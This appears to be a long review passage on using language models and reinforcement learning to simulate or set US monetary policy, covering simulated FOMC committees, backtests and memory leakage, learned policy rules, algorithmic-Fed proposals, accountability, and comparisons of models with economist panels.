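The first draft, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), applied an earlier form of this procedure to the July 2025 meeting alone. The agents' first recommendations ranged from 4.18% for the simulated Christopher Waller to 4.62% for the simulated Alberto Musalem. The discussion ended at 4.42% on average and the voting model at 4.38%. Both figures are within the 4.25–4.50% range that the real FOMC left unchanged. No simulated member dissented in either track, but at the real meeting Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for a cut.

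The match on the rate is less impressive than it looks. The range is 25 basis points wide, and the agents' average first recommendation was 4.375%, its exact midpoint, so any committee inclined to leave the rate unchanged would have fallen within it. The news summary also drew on articles published up to July 31, a day after the real committee announced its decision, so the agents may have read about the decision. In the 2026 version, the data stop before each decision.

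Kazinnik and Sinclair also gave the agents a weaker jobs report, with a gain of only 73,000 jobs in July and 258,000 fewer jobs in May and June than first reported. They emphasize the results of 4.30% for the discussion and 4.32% for the voting model, but those runs also included political pressure. With the jobs report alone, the rates were 4.33% and 4.32%, or 9 and 5.5 basis points below the original run, and no agent dissented. A real committee would probably also move slightly towards lower rates, but the agents' move was partly prompted, because the chair's instructions included the sentence "Treat labor as softer."

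### Political pressure, first assumed and then measured

In the 2025 draft's political-pressure run, at least one member dissented in 88% of the simulated discussions and 61% of the voting-model meetings. The average rate barely changed, falling from 4.42% to 4.38% in the discussions and rising from 4.38% to 4.39% in the voting model.

Most of that dissent follows from the assumptions. Kazinnik and Sinclair set the chair's proposal 10 basis points below the median and gave it less weight. They lowered the preferred rate of anyone with a good chance of succeeding Jerome Powell as chair, and made it easier for such a candidate to dissent in favor of a cut. They gave Waller a 90% chance of the job, and in the voting model the simulated Waller cast 6,062 of the 6,113 dissenting votes. The run simulates what would happen if a leading candidate courted the president. The researchers guessed that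 he would, and GPT-4o had little influence on that guess.

The 2026 version replaces this run with a better experiment, set at the July 2026 meeting. The president demands a rate of 2.625%, 100 basis points below the current one. In the private variant, only the chair's proposal changes, moving anywhere from none to all of the way towards the demanded rate. In the public variant, the proposal moves the same way, but every member also reads about the president's campaign, which contains no economic news. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran each setting five times.

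Private pressure had no effect. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, the final rate was 3.80%, against 3.81% without pressure. Between eight and eleven of the other eleven members voted against any proposal that moved towards the president's demand, so it failed and the median replaced it. The public campaign lowered the rate by a further 9.7 basis points, with a standard error of 1.9. When the president demanded a rise of 100 basis points instead, the public campaign raised the rate by 11.5 basis points. Two other wordings of the campaign for a cut gave similar results.

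The agents moved about a tenth of the way towards the president's demand, whether it was for higher or lower rates. If GPT-4o had kept a dovish lean while playing its roles, it would probably have moved further in response to a demand for cuts, and it did not. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser, because a paragraph about the president's wishes changed its recommendation although the economy had not changed. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare this to Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed before the 1972 election, which they argue also worked through policymakers' beliefs.

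### Twenty-six years of meetings

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past events whose outcomes the researcher already knows. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran theirs on 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting they gave the agents the actual rate, previous statement and list of members, so an error at one meeting couldn't carry over to the next. The table shows errors in basis points for the two tracks, a forecast that the rate will not change, and a version of the Taylor rule.

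| Method | Average error, all meetings | Right direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 rate changes | Right direction, 74 rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated discussion | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Voting model | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The voting model did about as well as the discussion, so nearly all the accuracy came from the agents' first recommendations. The agents based these on the profiles, the data and the previous statement, in which the real committee often hints at its next move. Removing either the chair's opening or the first round of discussion left accuracy unchanged but raised dissent by roughly 40%.

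The researchers revised the procedure while they could see its accuracy. In slides on *FOMC In Silico* for an ECB conference in March 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) reported that it got the direction right in 77.2% of 215 meetings. By July the figure was 90.8% of 218 meetings, nearly all of them the same ones. The revisions may be real improvements, but a procedure revised against known answers tends to do worse on new cases. The slides also list sensitivity to prompt wording and model choice among its limitations.

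### Other ways to build a committee

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used GPT-4o mini to play five voting members, a staff economist and a lawyer. The economist drafts three options for the rate. The members form private views, present and debate them, hear advice from the lawyer, and then vote. The simulated committee matched six of the eight FOMC decisions of 2018. It raised the rate in January when the Fed held, and held in September when the Fed raised. Individual agents voted in the same direction as their real counterparts in between 37.5% and 87.5% of meetings, excluding Janet Yellen, who voted only once that year.

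*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of member instead of named people. Its designers derived the types by grouping past FOMC members by traits such as tenure and hawkishness. They tested the system with GPT-4o on the 16 meetings of 2023 and 2024. The most accurate version, which makes the agents reason in steps of at most 30 words, was right on 15 of the 16 (93.75%). Its one error was in the size of a move, and it got every direction right. The basic version was right on 14.

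FedSight's agents also see Fed members' published rate projections and the odds of a rise or cut implied by futures, which are bets on the Fed's next decision. Traders usually have a good idea of that decision two days before a meeting, so the most informative comparison would have been with a forecast copied from the futures market. Hou and colleagues instead compared their system with other forecasting models.

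Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs*, chose a harder test. They picked 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the decision differed from both the one before and the one after. Seven GPT-4o mini agents, ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, debated for up to ten rounds. The theory behind the design treats each agent's stance as a hidden variable, $\theta$:

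$$P(\text{vote}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{vote} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{data, other votes})$$

For example, suppose hawks vote for a rise 60% of the time and doves 20%, and an agent is equally likely to be either. Its chance of voting for a rise is 40%. After it sees two colleagues vote for a rise, under the formula it is nine times as likely to be a hawk as a dove, and its chance of voting for a rise goes up to 56%. Agents can therefore follow one another without learning anything new about the economy. In the experiment, however, the researchers wrote the stances into the prompts, so they weren't hidden.

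The debate produced the right answer at 31 of the 60 meetings, one more than always answering "hold" would have. The committee never predicted a rise when the Fed cut rates or a cut when the Fed raised them, but it predicted only 7 of the 15 rises and 4 of the 15 cuts. Takano and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score weights rises, holds and cuts equally, so always answering "hold" would score only 0.22.

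The newest design, from July 2026, produces an index instead of a vote. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, collected 24,333 statements by 17 of the 19 sitting FOMC participants. When an agent answers a question about monetary policy, a search program supplies the most relevant statements by the member it is playing. Each question opens with current inflation, unemployment and the policy rate. A second program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and places them on a scale from typical dovish sentences to typical hawkish ones. The index is the average over all members.

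A simple classifier based on the index got 22 of 32 decisions from 2022 to 2025 right, or 69%. Asking the agents directly for a vote gave the right decision 53% of the time. Repeating the Fed's previous decision would have been right 78% of the time, although that method always misses turning points. The index caught two of the seven turning points and none of the six cuts. It does better as a measure of mood, since its level matches the policy rate eight meetings later much more closely than it matches the current rate.

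| Study | Model | Meetings | Right | Right if always "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 8 in 2018 | 6 | 4 |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16 in 2023–2024 | 15 | 9 |
| Takano and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 60 from 2000–2025 | 31 | 30 |
| Helm and Dassori | GPT-4o mini | 32 in 2022–2025 | 22 | 15 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | GPT-4o | 218 from 2000–2026 | 198 | 144 |

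The percentages in these papers aren't comparable because Takano and colleagues left out the easy meetings, Hou and colleagues supplied market odds, and Kazinnik and Sinclair supplied the previous statement.

### Memory and hindsight in backtests

A backtest can suffer from leakage if the model's training data includes the decision or if the researcher gives the model information that nobody had at the time.

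The second kind is easier to prevent. The Fed publishes transcripts of its meetings five years late, so Helm and Dassori file each transcript under its release date and use only material from before the day of the meeting. When they filed transcripts under the meeting date instead, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, a gain of two meetings that came from hindsight. Economic statistics raise the same problem, because agencies revise them for years. In *Forecasting Federal Fund Rates with AI*, Chan-Lau, Quach and Shi (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as a central bank adviser and forecast the policy rate using revised figures that the committees of the time never saw. Kazinnik and Sinclair instead use archived data as they stood before each meeting.

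The models' memory of past events is harder to deal with. Seok and colleagues withheld the staff paper that listed the real policy options, but GPT-4o mini's training data run years past 2018. Takano and colleagues report no check for memory, and their prompts give the month of each meeting. Hou and colleagues argue that their agents reason from the data and outperform models that rely on memory, but they don't test this. Six of FedSight's 16 meetings took place before October 2023, the training cutoff that Kazinnik and Sinclair give for GPT-4o.

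Kazinnik and Sinclair tested whether GPT-4o remembered the decisions by asking for each one without showing it any economic data. It correctly stated the rate change for 97.2% of the meetings. They then checked whether the simulation used this knowledge. Nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model recalled correctly when asked, including the emergency cut of March 2020, so the agents were not just copying remembered answers.

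They also argue that accuracy was about the same before and after the training cutoff. This argument is weaker because the later meetings were easier to forecast. After the cutoff, the Fed changed its rate six times, by 175 basis points in total, so a forecast of no change at each of the 22 meetings would have missed by an average of 8.0 basis points. Together with the published average for all 218 meetings, this implies that the same forecast missed by an average of about 13.1 basis points at the earlier ones.

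| Average error in basis points | 196 meetings before the cutoff | 22 meetings after it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated discussion | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| No change | 13.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation was about 5 basis points more accurate than the no-change forecast when GPT-4o could have known the outcome, and about 1 basis point less accurate when it couldn't. Its advantage in predicting the direction of rates also shrank. From September 2023 to June 2026 it was right at 18 of 23 meetings, while always predicting "hold" would have been right at 17. Helm and Dassori also found that their classifier did no better than always predicting "hold" after the training data ended. These samples are too small to prove that memory helped, and the simulation may do better in years when rates move a lot. But most of the evidence for its skill comes from meetings that GPT-4o had read about.

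Forecasts made before the decision avoid the problem. Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded some in April 2026 and got the next two meetings wrong. They predicted a small cut in April and a small rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. They then corrected the procedure, which now gives a hold for both meetings, but only in retrospect. From July 2026 they store each forecast in a public archive about a week before the meeting. With eight meetings a year, the record will take a long time to become informative.

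### Scored on imitation

Even a perfect record of predicting FOMC decisions would not show which policies the model itself prefers. A persona prompt tells the model whose choices to reproduce, and the researcher measures how closely it does so. High accuracy shows that the model can work out what the FOMC will do from the members' profiles, the data and the last statement. A model that accurately simulates a hawk may still favor lower rates when it answers without a persona.

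Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments show how much the roles matter. They ran three simulated committees through four meetings in an invented economy where unemployment climbs from 4.3% to 5.4% while underlying inflation stays above 3%. The committee modelled on the actual members of mid-2026 ended the year with a rate of 2.96%. Replacing four of the twelve members with well-known doves lowered the final rate to 2.38%, and replacing four with hawks raised it to 4.06%. GPT-4o made all of these decisions from the same data, so none of the three rates can be treated as evidence of GPT-4o's own bias. The wording of a single profile can matter too. With an earlier, simplified profile, the simulated Warsh sided with the doves at about 3.4%, while the fuller profile produced a hold at 3.64%.

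A bias in the underlying model might still show through the roles, in which case the committee's errors would tend to fall on one side. Over all 218 meetings, the simulated rate was on average only 2.3 basis points too high, but it was 15.8 too low during the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 and 7.6 too high between 2015 and 2019. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated committee takes smaller steps than the Fed did in emergencies. It raised the rate by between 23 and 38 basis points at four meetings in 2022 when the Fed raised it by 75, and in March 2020 it cut by about 35 when the Fed cut by 100. It would therefore have looked dovish in a test limited to 2022 and hawkish in one limited to March 2020.

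Takano and colleagues ran a control without assigned stances, which is the closest these studies come to getting an answer from a model with no role. GPT-4o mini cast 111 votes for a rise, 280 for a hold and 29 for a cut. Cuts made up 7% of its votes but 25% of the real decisions, while rises made up 26% of its votes and 25% of the real decisions. When stances were assigned, even the strongly dovish agent voted for a rise more often than for a cut before the debate (15 times against 13).

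That result leans away from rate cuts compared with the Fed's actual decisions. It is compatible with Chupilkin's experiment, in which the same model, playing a central bank governor, responded more negatively to unemployment than to inflation. Takano and colleagues asked what the central bank would do, while Chupilkin asked what a governor should accept. A model can rate unemployment as the worse problem and still predict that central banks will be slow to cut rates.

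### Three models with no one to imitate

Charles Fitzgerald, who welcomed the proposal for an algorithmic Fed, runs an informal exercise without member profiles that he calls the Federal Agentic Market Committee. In October 2026 he gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompt, asking each to act as chair of the Federal Reserve with 2% inflation and maximum sustainable employment as its only goals. He told them to follow a Taylor rule by default, limit changes to 50 basis points in normal times and prefer inertia when the data conflicted. According to Platformonomics' *Federal Reserve Issues Federal Agentic Market Committee Statement (October 2026)* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude voted to hold the rate at 3.75–4.00%, and Gemini voted to raise it by 25 basis points.

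Each model found its own figures for the rule. The table lists each set of figures, the rate that Taylor's original formula produces from it, and the difference between that rate and the current midpoint of 3.875%.

| Model | Natural rate | Inflation | Output gap | Taylor rule | Above current rate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.75% | 3.4% | 0 | 4.85% | 97.5 points | hold |
| Claude | 1% | about 3% | about 0 | 4.5% | 62.5 points | hold |
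| Gemini | 1–1.25% | 3.4% | −0.2 to 0 | 5.0–5.35% | 112.5–147.5 points | up 25 |

Part of the disagreement between Claude and Gemini is about facts. Claude used a lower inflation figure and attributed much of headline inflation to energy prices, which a rate rise wouldn't bring down. ChatGPT used the same inflation figure as Gemini, and the rule gave a rate almost a point above the current one when applied to its inputs, yet it chose to hold because employment growth had weakened and the natural rate was uncertain. All three chose rates well below the rule's. That isn't enough to call them dovish, because they were prompted to be patient and move in small steps.

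Fitzgerald posted the votes on October 27, the day before the FOMC was due to announce its own decision, so no model's training data could have included the outcome. Gemini's dissent was within the range of opinion at the real Fed, where some policymakers later suggested a possible rise of 50 basis points for December.

A majority vote that matches or misses the FOMC's decision at one meeting is weak evidence about the models. The Fed held at 144 of the 218 meetings in Kazinnik and Sinclair's backtest, so a program that always votes to hold would be right about two-thirds of the time. A model that was right 90% of the time would need about 16 meetings, or two years, for its record to be two standard errors above that rate. Fitzgerald also published only one answer from each model. Claude described its vote as a close call, and a second run might have turned a 2–1 vote to hold into a 2–1 vote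 to raise.

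## Giving the model an explicit goal

Fitzgerald told his three models to aim for 2% inflation and maximum sustainable employment, but he didn't tell them how much of one to give up for the other. A programmer can specify that trade-off too, as the λ in a loss function. Then nobody has to infer it from vignettes, and an argument with Ruth about unemployment can focus on one published figure. The forecast and the beliefs about what rate changes do must still be supplied separately, usually by a mathematical model of the economy.

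An adviser given a written goal may also ignore whatever the goal omits. If it minimized a loss made up only of inflation and unemployment, it would ignore pollution, for which GPT-4o mini deducted 16 points as a central bank governor. It would also ignore bank stress, which most central bankers would want the goal to include.

Central bank staff already do calculations of this kind. The Bundesbank (2023) describes optimal policy projections, which start from the interest rates markets expect and work out the change that would best fulfil the mandate. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) explains how to compute them, first in a textbook model and then in larger ones. The results inform policymakers, who still make the decision.

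### Learning a rule by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used this method in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* to find a rule for the US policy rate. They could not test thousands of interest rates on a real economy, so they first built two small simulated ones from quarterly US data for 1987 to 2007.

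Each economy consists of two equations, which predict the output gap and inflation from their recent values and from past policy rates. The first economy is linear, so doubling a rate rise doubles its effect. The second uses small neural networks instead, so the effect of a rate rise can depend on the state of the economy. The neural networks fit the historical data better, with an average squared error about a quarter lower.

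The program's reward each quarter is a loss function with a minus sign in front:

$$r = -0.5(\pi - 2)^2 - 0.5y^2$$

The reward peaks at zero when inflation is 2% and the output gap, $y$, is closed. Inflation of 3% with a closed gap gives a reward of −0.5. Hinterlang and Tänzer added a heavy extra penalty for misses of more than two points, to steer training away from extreme outcomes.

Training uses two more networks, an actor and a critic. The actor sets the policy rate from inflation and the output gap, and cannot set it below zero. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow from a given rate, counting later quarters slightly less. Each run starts from the conditions of a randomly chosen quarter in the real data. The actor picks a rate, and the algorithm adds random noise to it so that training also covers rates the actor would not have picked. The simulator then adds random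 economic shocks and calculates the next quarter. The algorithm uses the resulting reward to correct the critic, and adjusts the actor towards rates with higher estimated rewards. A run ends when inflation and the output gap are both within 0.3 points of their targets, or after 50 quarters. One round of training has 500 runs.

### The same goal produced different rules

Hinterlang and Tänzer then replayed the two decades with each rule in place of the Fed, keeping the historical shocks. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better, and the rate each formula gives when inflation is 3% and the output gap is −1. The Taylor rule here assumes a natural rate of 2%.

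| Rule | Formula | Rate in the example | Loss, linear economy | Loss, neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Fed policy | none | none | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | $1 + 1.5\pi + 0.5y$ | 5.0% | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced approach | $1 + 1.5\pi + y$ | 4.5% | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned in the linear economy | $1.14 + 2.54\pi + 0.42y$ | 8.3% | 1.80 | not tested |
| Learned in the neural-network economy | $0.86 + 1.35\pi + 0.78y$ | 4.1% | not tested | 1.18 |
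| Same, with a flexible rule | a neural network | none | not tested | 1.04 |

The paper's headline result is that learned linear rules reduce the central bank's loss by over 35% compared with actual policy, and flexible rules reduce it by over 43%. Both figures come from the neural-network economy. In the linear economy, the best learned rule is only 6% better than the Fed.

Both formulas were learned with the same goal, but in the example one gives a rate of 8.3% and the other 4.1%. Anyone judging by the coefficients would call the first a hawk and the second a dove. The whole difference comes from the economies in which they were learned, so it is a difference in beliefs rather than weights. Writing down λ therefore removes one source of disagreement between advisers, but their recommended rates can still differ by about four percentage points.

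Neither economy is a very convincing place to learn. In the linear one, raising the policy rate by a point directly lowers inflation in the next quarter by about 0.01 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, which probably explains why such different rules produced similar losses. In the neural-network economy, a higher rate raises inflation whenever output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while cheaper computers helped hold prices down.

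This oddity is why the Taylor rule scores so badly. In the simulated 1990, inflation is about 3% and the output gap is about −2. The Taylor rule then sets a rate one point higher than Ruth's rule, the balanced approach, which doubles the weight on output. In this economy the higher rate raises inflation, and higher inflation depresses output, so the economy drifts further and further from its targets. Ruth's rule avoids this drift and scores within 9% of the best learned formula. The Taylor rule's loss of 7.36 is poor evidence about the rule itself because it results from how this simulator behaves.

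The comparison with the Fed is also uneven because the simulated economies reflect all twenty years of revised data, while the Fed had to decide as the figures came in. Hinterlang and Tänzer say they don't mean to criticize the Fed and present the exercise as a proof that the method works.

They tested their formulas again in eleven macroeconomic models built by other economists. Averaged over inflation and output, the formula learned in the linear economy produced 12% less variance than the Taylor rule, and the one learned in the neural-network economy produced 11% more. Versions that also respond to the previous quarter's figures produced about 20% less than the Taylor rule. Only one of the four formulas beat the Taylor rule on both inflation and output, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the test as showing smaller variances under the learned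 formulas. The test excluded the flexible rules behind the 43% figure because they need nonlinear models.

### Training a language model in a simulator

Hinterlang and Tänzer's program works only with figures for inflation and output. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) propose training a language model in much the same way. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is a set of equations for a whole economy, in which households, firms and policymakers respond to one another and to random shocks. Dubey and colleagues connected six such simulators to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download.

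At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy, the available policy levers, and a signal of how economic commentary has changed since the last period. It replies with a lever, such as monetary policy, and the size of the change. The simulator then advances one period and returns the new state and a reward. The model makes four decisions in each run. It may add a short rationale, but this earns no reward, so a persuasive argument can't make up for a bad result.

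Leaving out an optional penalty for volatile commentary, the reward is

$$r_t = c\,\tanh(\Delta_t) - \rho u_t^2 - p$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the fall in the loss since the previous turn, as a share of the initial loss. The loss is a weighted sum of squared misses on inflation, output and, in some simulators, unemployment, and the researchers choose the weights. The $\tanh$ limits the reward for very large improvements. The second term reduces the reward for big policy changes, where $u_t$ is the size of the change, and $p$ is a penalty for invalid answers.

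A rate rise may take several quarters to lower inflation, so the training algorithm must identify which earlier decision led to a later reward. Dubey and colleagues plan to compare two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic, as Hinterlang and Tänzer did, to estimate the value of each step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) starts four runs from the same economy and reinforces everything the model did in the better ones, including any bad decisions. GRPO gets no training signal if all four runs score the same.

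Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported which rates the trained model chooses, and the October 2026 version of their paper has placeholders for those results. It specifies that the trained model's economic loss will be compared with the losses from doing nothing, acting at random, following a simple rule and using the untrained model. For episodes from the ECB's history, they will score the direction and timing of the response and the resulting loss, and will give no credit for matching what the ECB did. The simulated committees of Kazinnik and Sinclair were scored mainly on whether they matched real decisions.

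The only policy results so far come from actions that the researchers picked by hand. They expose a problem with the reward: the scores covered too short a period, so they included the immediate harm from acting but missed much of the later benefit. In a simulated recession, a small rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. After a shock to firms' costs, a rate rise increased the loss from 2,664 to 2,996. Of the five actions tested, only a tiny rate rise during stagflation helped, lowering the loss from 334 to 333 when the loss gave extra weight to inflation.

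A model trained on that reward would learn to leave rates alone. In a recession it would look hawkish, although nobody had given it a hawkish goal. For this reason, Dubey and colleagues plan to test longer horizons. They attribute the mixed results for stagflation to the weights on inflation and output, but the two actions they compare also differ in size, so the cause is unclear.

### How people respond to a known rule

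The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that equations estimated under one policy may stop holding under another, because people change their behavior when policy changes. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, applies to Hinterlang and Tänzer's economies. In the linear economy, if output and the policy rate don't change, an unexpected one-point rise in inflation grows to about 1.35 points a year later. That persistence partly reflects what American workers and firms expected of the Fed at the time. If a published rule led them to expect inflation to return to 2% soon, they might accept smaller wage and price increases. Inflation would then fade faster, and a rule trained on more persistent inflation would raise rates too far.

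Hinterlang and Tänzer expect the effect to be small because the Fed was already pursuing low inflation in those years. Their formula for the linear economy weakens that argument, since it responds to inflation far more strongly than the Taylor rule and sets higher rates on average than the Fed did. Their test in eleven outside models is a better answer, because most of those models include people who anticipate policy. But the models generally assume that people understand the economy and the rule perfectly. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) propose using reinforcement learning to represent people with more limited understanding. A simulator could in principle train the public and the central bank together.

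### Choosing the weights is political

Equal weights of 0.5 on inflation and the output gap amount to a λ of 4, which makes a point of excess unemployment four times as bad as a point of excess inflation. This is because the loss squares each miss, and a point of unemployment goes with about two points of lost output. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that treating inflation and unemployment equally would mean a weight of only 0.125 on the output gap. They keep 0.5 because other economists found that a high weight on output improves people's welfare in a DSGE model.

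The published results can be used to score the same simulated histories with other weights. The table gives the reduction in loss compared with actual Fed policy in the neural-network economy.

| Rule | Equal weights on inflation and output gap | Equal weights on inflation and unemployment | Inflation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced approach | 32% | 27% | 18% |
| Learned formula | 38% | 30% | 19% |
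| Flexible learned rule | 46% | 32% | 12% |

The flexible rule goes from first place to last when only inflation counts. Retraining it with the new weights might well restore its lead, but training cannot determine which column to use. The ECB's treaty points towards the right-hand side of the table, while American law leaves the choice open. Whether to include other goals is a similar decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a eurozone study by Khundadze and Semmler that added public debt to the goals. The program learned to use transfers between northern and southern countries, which are among the most contentious issues in European politics.

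### From Friedman's computer to "Milton"

The economist Milton Friedman wanted a computer to run monetary policy. *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) quotes one of Friedman's last interviews, in which he suggested a program that would increase the quantity of money by 3% to 5% a year. He accepted that a wise and talented manager could sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare.

Friedman also thought the Fed resisted the rule because adopting it was against the policymakers' own interests. In remarks that the Cato Institute published, he argued that steady money growth would have avoided the previous twenty years of inflation entirely and left only modest ups and downs. It would also have turned the Fed into "a modest accounting agency", whose chairman nobody would have called the second most important person in the country.

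Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a biographer of the former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, revived the idea in a *New York Times* essay on November 26, 2026, headlined "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." He wrote that advances in AI mean "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and called the proposed system Milton, a name Fitzgerald has adopted for his own bot.

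A system responsible for both price stability and maximum employment, the two goals in Mallaby's headline, needs a forecast, an estimate of how rate changes affect jobs, and a value for λ. Friedman's computer would have needed none of these, because it would only have increased the money supply at a fixed rate. The weakness of his rule was that the relationship between money and prices proved unstable, and most central banks gave up targets for money growth.

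Fitzgerald has argued for a bot since 2009, when he published a mock press release nominating one called Monet 3.0 to bring stability and consistency to policy. When he reissued it in *Let a Bot Run the Federal Reserve* (2021), he added that a bot would have no insider-trading problem. In a comment on his post *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026), he noted that a model had put the policy rate a point too high because its training data was old. Giving the model an explicit goal would not correct that error.

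Fed Chair Warsh has described a narrower role for AI. He expects it to change monetary policy through better forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). Better forecasts could improve decisions without anyone having to agree on λ.

### Who answers for the rule

The main objection to an automated central bank is accountability. Mustacchi points out that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for a mistake. Wozniak (2026), in the Minneapolis Fed column *From the director*, reports a similar view from an architect, who said that AI was rapidly contributing to building design, but that humans would remain essential because architects also take responsibility for a building's safety.

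Supporters of rules can reply that a published formula is easier to inspect than a committee. According to Baum (2016), in *Maybe a computer could replace the Fed's Janet Yellen?*, economists value a rule mainly because it makes policy transparent and predictable. Anyone with the latest data could apply one of Hinterlang and Tänzer's formulas and check whether the central bank had followed it, whereas the twelve voters on the FOMC have never published their λs. The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Hold the Federal Reserve Accountable to the Public Interest* (October 2026) also calls for greater transparency at the Fed, along with stronger oversight by Congress.

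This reply is strongest for simple formulas, which weren't the best performers. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge a trade-off between performance and transparency. Their best flexible rule sets a lower rate when output rises above its sustainable level, even if inflation is above target. They suspect the training data contained too few such situations. They found the quirk by plotting the network's responses, and most readers would have missed it in a list of coefficients.

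A language model is harder still to inspect, since even the small one that Dubey and colleagues use has about 1.5 billion parameters. But anyone with a copy can ask what it would do at 6% inflation, then at 7%, and can go through many more cases than a committee would agree to answer. The answers are useful only if they don't depend heavily on the wording of the question.

Inspecting a rule also doesn't settle who is responsible when it fails. Hinterlang and Tänzer say their rules suit normal times, because the data stop before the financial crisis, and they recommend updating the simulated economy regularly. Somebody would have to approve each update and decide when to override the rule in an emergency. Friedman recognized part of this problem in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, where he asked how to write a rule into law, make it accountable and give the Fed's board a reason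 to follow it.

Mustacchi proposes keeping a record of what the system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it. For an automated central bank, the record would also need to include who chose λ and who approved the simulator. A legislature could question those people as it questions governors now.

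## Comparing models with economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business asks panels of leading academic economists in the United States and Europe to respond to policy propositions, and publishes their answers. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these propositions to 15 language models and compared the results with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. This is the most direct comparison of models and economists so far, but it uses the economists' answers as the benchmark, so it can't show whether those answers were right.

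The propositions date from November 2011 to January 2026 and cover topics including trade, taxes, monetary policy and financial regulation. Panel members choose "Strongly Agree", "Agree", "Uncertain", "Disagree" or "Strongly Disagree", or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt began "You are an expert academic economist" and asked each model for one of the five answers, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating. The models ran at temperature zero, so the answers don't show how close a model came to choosing a different one.

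### How often the models gave the panel's answer

Gürdal and Torul count an answer as accurate if it matches the panel's most common answer, which statisticians call the modal vote.

| | Same answer as the panel | Within one step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 8.0 |
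| Grok 3 | 59.3% | 91.3% | 7.1 |
| Grok 4 | 59.0% | 91.9% | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 89.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 92.4% | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6% | 91.9% | 7.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.0% | 88.7% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | 54.8% | 90.9% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
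| Individual economists | 52.4% | not reported | 5.8 |

The models' match rates of 45% to 65% compare well with the economists' own rate, shown in the last row. Economists who gave an opinion matched their own panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models matched it more often. Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 did far worse than Grok 3.

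These scores come from a single prompt. Gürdal and Torul left extended reasoning off, except in DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Reasoner, which always reason at length. A different prompt or more reasoning could change the ranking.

The models almost never chose "Strongly Agree". The table below adds a column that leaves out economists who gave no opinion, since the models did not have that option.

| Answer | Economists, all responses | Economists with an opinion | Models, average |
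|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | | |

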